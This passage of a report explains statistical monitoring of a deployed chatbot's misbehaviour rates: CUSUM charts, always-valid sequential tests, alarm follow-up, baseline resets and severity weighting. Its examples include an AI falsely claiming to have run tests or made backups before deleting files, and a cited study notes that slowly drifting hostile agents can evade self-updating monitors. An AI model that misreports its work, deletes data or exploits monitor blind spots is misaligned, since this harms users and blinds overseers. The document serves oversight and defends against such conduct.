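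Both limits assume that the true rate is steady when nothing is wrong, but OpenAI's rates varied from week to week even within one release. If the true rate has a weekly standard deviation of 20%, the limit of 36 produces about 12 false alarms a year instead of fewer than one. The developer should measure the ordinary weekly variation before choosing a limit.

### A cumulative sum

Four weeks in a row with about 30 events each are strong evidence of a higher rate, even if no single week reaches 36. A weekly limit misses this pattern because it tests each week separately. A cumulative-sum chart, which E. S. Page introduced for industrial inspection in 1954, can detect it by adding up the excess from week to week.

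The chart needs a specific change to look for, here a rise from 20 events a week to 30. Each week's evidence is the logarithm of how much more likely the count is at the higher rate:

evidence = count × ln(30 ÷ 20) − (30 − 20) = 0.4055 × count − 10

This is zero at a count of 24.7 and positive above it. Dividing everything by 0.4055 puts the score into units of events:

new score = old score + count − 24.7, or zero if the result is negative

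The reset to zero stops a run of good weeks from building up credit that would hide a later problem.

In *E-detectors*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) describe a simple way to set the alarm level. If the alarm sounds when the logarithmic score reaches ln(N), false alarms will be at least N weeks apart on average. To average no more than one false alarm a year across 20 behaviours, N must be 1,040. The alarm level is then ln(1,040) ÷ 0.4055, or 17.1 events.

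In this run, the rate rises by half at the start of week 4.

| Week | True average | Count | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22 | 0 + 22 − 24.7 = −2.7 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 26 | 0 + 26 − 24.7 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 20 | 18 | 1.3 + 18 − 24.7 = −5.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 30 | 28 | 0 + 28 − 24.7 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 30 | 33 | 3.3 + 33 − 24.7 | 11.6 |
| 6 | 30 | 27 | 11.6 + 27 − 24.7 | 13.9 |
| 7 | 30 | 32 | 13.9 + 32 − 24.7 | 21.2 (alarm) |

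The alarm comes in the fourth week of the higher rate, which is about average for a rise of this size. A limit of 36 would have missed the change entirely. A limit of 30 would have caught it in week 5, but would also have produced 23 false alarms a year. The formula for the alarm level is cautious, so a developer that simulated its own data could probably lower the level and react sooner.

### Always-valid tests

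A cumulative-sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm, whereas an always-valid sequential test limits the chance of ever raising one, however often anyone looks at the data. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) explains that dividing the error rate among all the tests is a poor substitute, because successive tests share most of their data and the correction is therefore much stricter than necessary.

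An always-valid test works like a bet. The developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets each week that the average is 30 events rather than the forecast 20. A week with 30 events multiplies the stake by 8.7 (1.5³⁰ × e⁻¹⁰), and a week with 20 events cuts it to 15% of its value. If the forecast is right, the bet is fair, and the stake has at most a 1 in 400 chance of ever reaching 400. If the developer raises an alarm for a behaviour only when its stake reaches 400, the total chance of a false alarm across 20 behaviours is at most 5%, however long the tests run.

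This simple version is slow to detect a change that comes late. On the counts in the table, a test that began in week 4 would raise the alarm in week 7, with a stake of about 5,700. A test that began in week 1 would have a stake of only about 225 by then, because the ordinary weeks reduced it. After ten weeks of exactly 20 events a week, the test would need almost nine weeks at the higher rate to regain its original stake.

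Zhang and colleagues' test is also always valid, but it dilutes late changes in another way. It raises an alarm when the average rate since launch exceeds the baseline by more than a set tolerance. If the rate matched the forecast for 50 weeks and then rose by half, the average would take 34 weeks to exceed the forecast by 20%, even with perfect data. To avoid this delay, Shin and colleagues start a new bet every week and combine the bets. The combined test reacts quickly to late changes but brings back occasional false alarms.

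| Rule | False alarms across 20 behaviours | Average wait if the rate rises by half | Average wait if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more in a week | About 23 a year | 1.9 weeks | 1.0 weeks |
| 36 or more in a week | 0.8 a year | 6.4 weeks | 1.3 weeks |
| Cumulative sum reaches 17.1 | At most 1 a year | About 4 weeks | Under 2 weeks |
| Always-valid stake reaches 400 | At most a 5% chance of any, ever | 3 to 4 weeks if the rise starts with the test, much longer otherwise | 1 to 2 weeks, with the same condition |

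The cumulative sum is the best default for a version that stays in service for months. Adding the weekly limit of 36 catches large jumps slightly sooner and still keeps false alarms below two a year. An always-valid test suits a question with a natural starting point, such as whether a new release is worse than its forecast.

Vaccine safety researchers already combine expected counts with sequential tests. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* describes monthly tests with a critical value fixed in advance and expected counts reduced to allow for reporting lag. A chatbot developer can make the same adjustment. If reviewers have read only 80% of a week's flagged replies, the expected count falls from 20 to 16. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* warns that sequential methods usually assume earlier data stay unchanged. If reviewers later reclassify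 old cases, the developer can't rely fully on the test's original limit on the false-alarm rate.

### What to do after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if somebody follows it up. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* reviewed 18 vaccine studies that used rapid monitoring and found that only a third later evaluated the results with a more robust study. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses for chatbots, including recalibration, an audit, human review, a fallback system and suspension of a feature. The plan orders its responses so that quick checks come before disruptive action, and it sets deadlines for the early ones.

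1. Check the data, within one working day.
2. Check the mix of use, on the same day.
3. Review the cases, within three days.
4. Restrict the affected feature or roll back the version, if the excess is real.
5. Revise the expected rate, only when the cause is known.

The first step after an alarm is to check the data, because data problems cause many alarms. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* applied the method to newborns with low Apgar scores, a quick measure of health at birth. There were 27 such babies in a year, ten more than expected. Even with that excess, the paper advises hospitals to check the accuracy of their records before doing anything else, since an alarm does not by itself prove that care has become worse. A chatbot developer should check for duplicated logs, a change in sampling and an updated grader.

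Re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled replies can reveal a changed grader, but only if the developer does it often enough. In one of Li's experiments, the grader became much harsher while the product stayed the same. With 200 labelled items and one re-scored for every five live ones, the method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs. With 50 items and one re-scored for every 20, it attributed the change to the product in 48 of the 60, because the main alarm went off long before the check on the grader had enough data. Li therefore waits a set period after an alarm before attributing the change to the product.

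The expected count has to be recalculated when the mix of turns shifts. If coding grows from 40,000 to 80,000 of the sampled turns and other conversation shrinks to 60,000, the expected count rises from 20 to 29, so 33 events would be 114% of expected, not 165%. The alarm rules also need the recalculated count. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, simulated more than 100,000 scenarios for heart surgery and found that a changing patient mix considerably affects false alarms, even on charts that adjust for each patient's risk.

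If the excess remains, reviewers read the confirmed events and look for a shared cause, such as one tool, one language or one recent change in instructions. If a single fault caused most of the events, they are linked, and their count overstates the statistical evidence. The repair would also be easier. Reviewers should write down any faults that aren't on the list of 20, since no trigger covers those.

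The decision to restrict or roll back should rest mainly on data from after the alarm. Weeks that set off an alarm tend to be unlucky ones, so the rate tends to fall afterwards even if nobody does anything. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* found that one month after an alert from England's national system for monitoring hospital deaths, the relative risk of death had fallen by 38%. But it estimated that chance alone could have caused one alert in five, and the researchers could not tell how much of the fall was due to the alerts.

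Suppose 62 events occur in the next two weeks, against 40 expected. The A/E ratio is 155%, with an interval of about 119% to 199%. The excess is real, but the best estimate of 15.5 per 100,000 is still below the limit of 20. The developer might then switch off the feature that accounts for most of the extra events and keep the version in service. With 90 events in those two weeks, the estimate would be 22.5 and the developer would have to withdraw the version under the plan. In severe cases, the developer shouldn't wait for two more weeks of data. If the model has claimed to make backups that don't exist, the developer should restrict that feature first and investigate afterwards.

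Revising the expected rate comes last because it is the only step that stops the alarm without helping users. It is justified when the forecast was wrong from the start or when the developer has knowingly accepted a slightly higher rate in return for another benefit. The change should be as narrow as the evidence allows. As with the car insurance prices that Brauer and colleagues tested, the developer should revise the overall level if the rate rose uniformly, but only the affected group's rate if the rise was limited to one group.

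### Who may reset the baseline

Any rule for resetting the baseline has to balance false alarms against the risk of missing slow, harmful changes. In simulations reported in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026), a fixed baseline raised alarms when AI agents were only learning from a changing environment. A baseline that updated itself avoided those alarms, but it let a hostile agent do lasting damage if its behaviour changed slowly enough. The researchers conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

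Repeated resetting has the same weakness. Suppose the rate of false claims rises by 10% every quarter, and each quarter the developer resets the baseline to the previous quarter's rate.

| Quarter | Events a week | A/E, reset baseline | A/E, original baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 24.2 | 110% | 121% |
| 4 | 29.3 | 110% | 146% |
| 6 | 35.4 | 110% | 177% |
| 8 | 42.9 | 110% | 214% |

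Every quarterly report shows actual events at 110% of expected. Over a 13-week quarter at the original rate, the developer would expect 260 events and see 286, a difference that chance could explain. But after two years the behaviour is more than twice as common as at the start. A cumulative sum that kept the original baseline would probably raise an alarm in the third quarter, when the average reaches 26.6 events a week. The limit of 40 events a week would not catch the problem until the eighth quarter.

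The lessons of GE's reserve test apply here too. Someone outside the product team should approve any reset of the baseline, the reasons should be put in writing, and every report should show the original baseline beside the new one. The approver should also refuse any reset while an alarm is open and require at least eight weeks of data from after the change, which at 20 events a week would be enough to estimate the new rate to within about 16%. A reset does not change the fixed limit of 20 per 100,000. Xie notes that when a major update changes the system's behaviour, old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. Until they are rebuilt, the fixed limit is the only trigger the developer can rely on.

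Lowering the expected rate should be easier than raising it. If an improvement cuts the actual rate to 5 per 100,000 and the expected rate stays at 10, the behaviour could later double in frequency without pushing the A/E ratio above 100%.

### Weighting by severity

The plan so far counts every false claim equally. The developer can instead weight each one by the harm it is likely to cause, as insurers weight deaths by the amount insured. Suppose there are 16 false claims in a week, against 20 expected.

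| False claim | Weight | Expected events | Actual events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor, such as a correction the model never made | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Costly, such as software tests it never ran | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Severe, such as a backup it never made before deleting files | 100 | 1 | 3 |
| Unweighted total | | 20 | 16 |
| Weighted total | | 155 | 349 |

By count, the A/E ratio is 80% and the model seems to have improved. By weight, the ratio is 225%. There were six fewer minor events than expected and two more severe ones, so any weighting that counts one severe event as more than three minor ones gives a worse result than expected. Few people would dispute that a deleted file with no backup is more than three times as bad as a minor event.

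It is less clear whether the model has become worse. When one severe event is expected per week, three or more occur by chance in about 8% of weeks. The standard deviation of the weighted total is 102, which is 66% of its mean of 155, compared with 22% for the plain count. It therefore takes almost nine weeks of weighted data to match the precision of one week of counts. The developer should keep the weekly triggers on counts, calculate the weighted ratio each quarter and have somebody investigate each severe event.

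The team has to choose the weights before seeing the results, because if it sets them afterwards it can get almost any verdict it wants. Reviewers should also assign severity without knowing which version produced the reply. Weights matter even more when a developer adds up different behaviours. OpenAI's 20 categories range from needless requests for confirmation to help with violent crime, and an unweighted total would treat one of each as equally bad.
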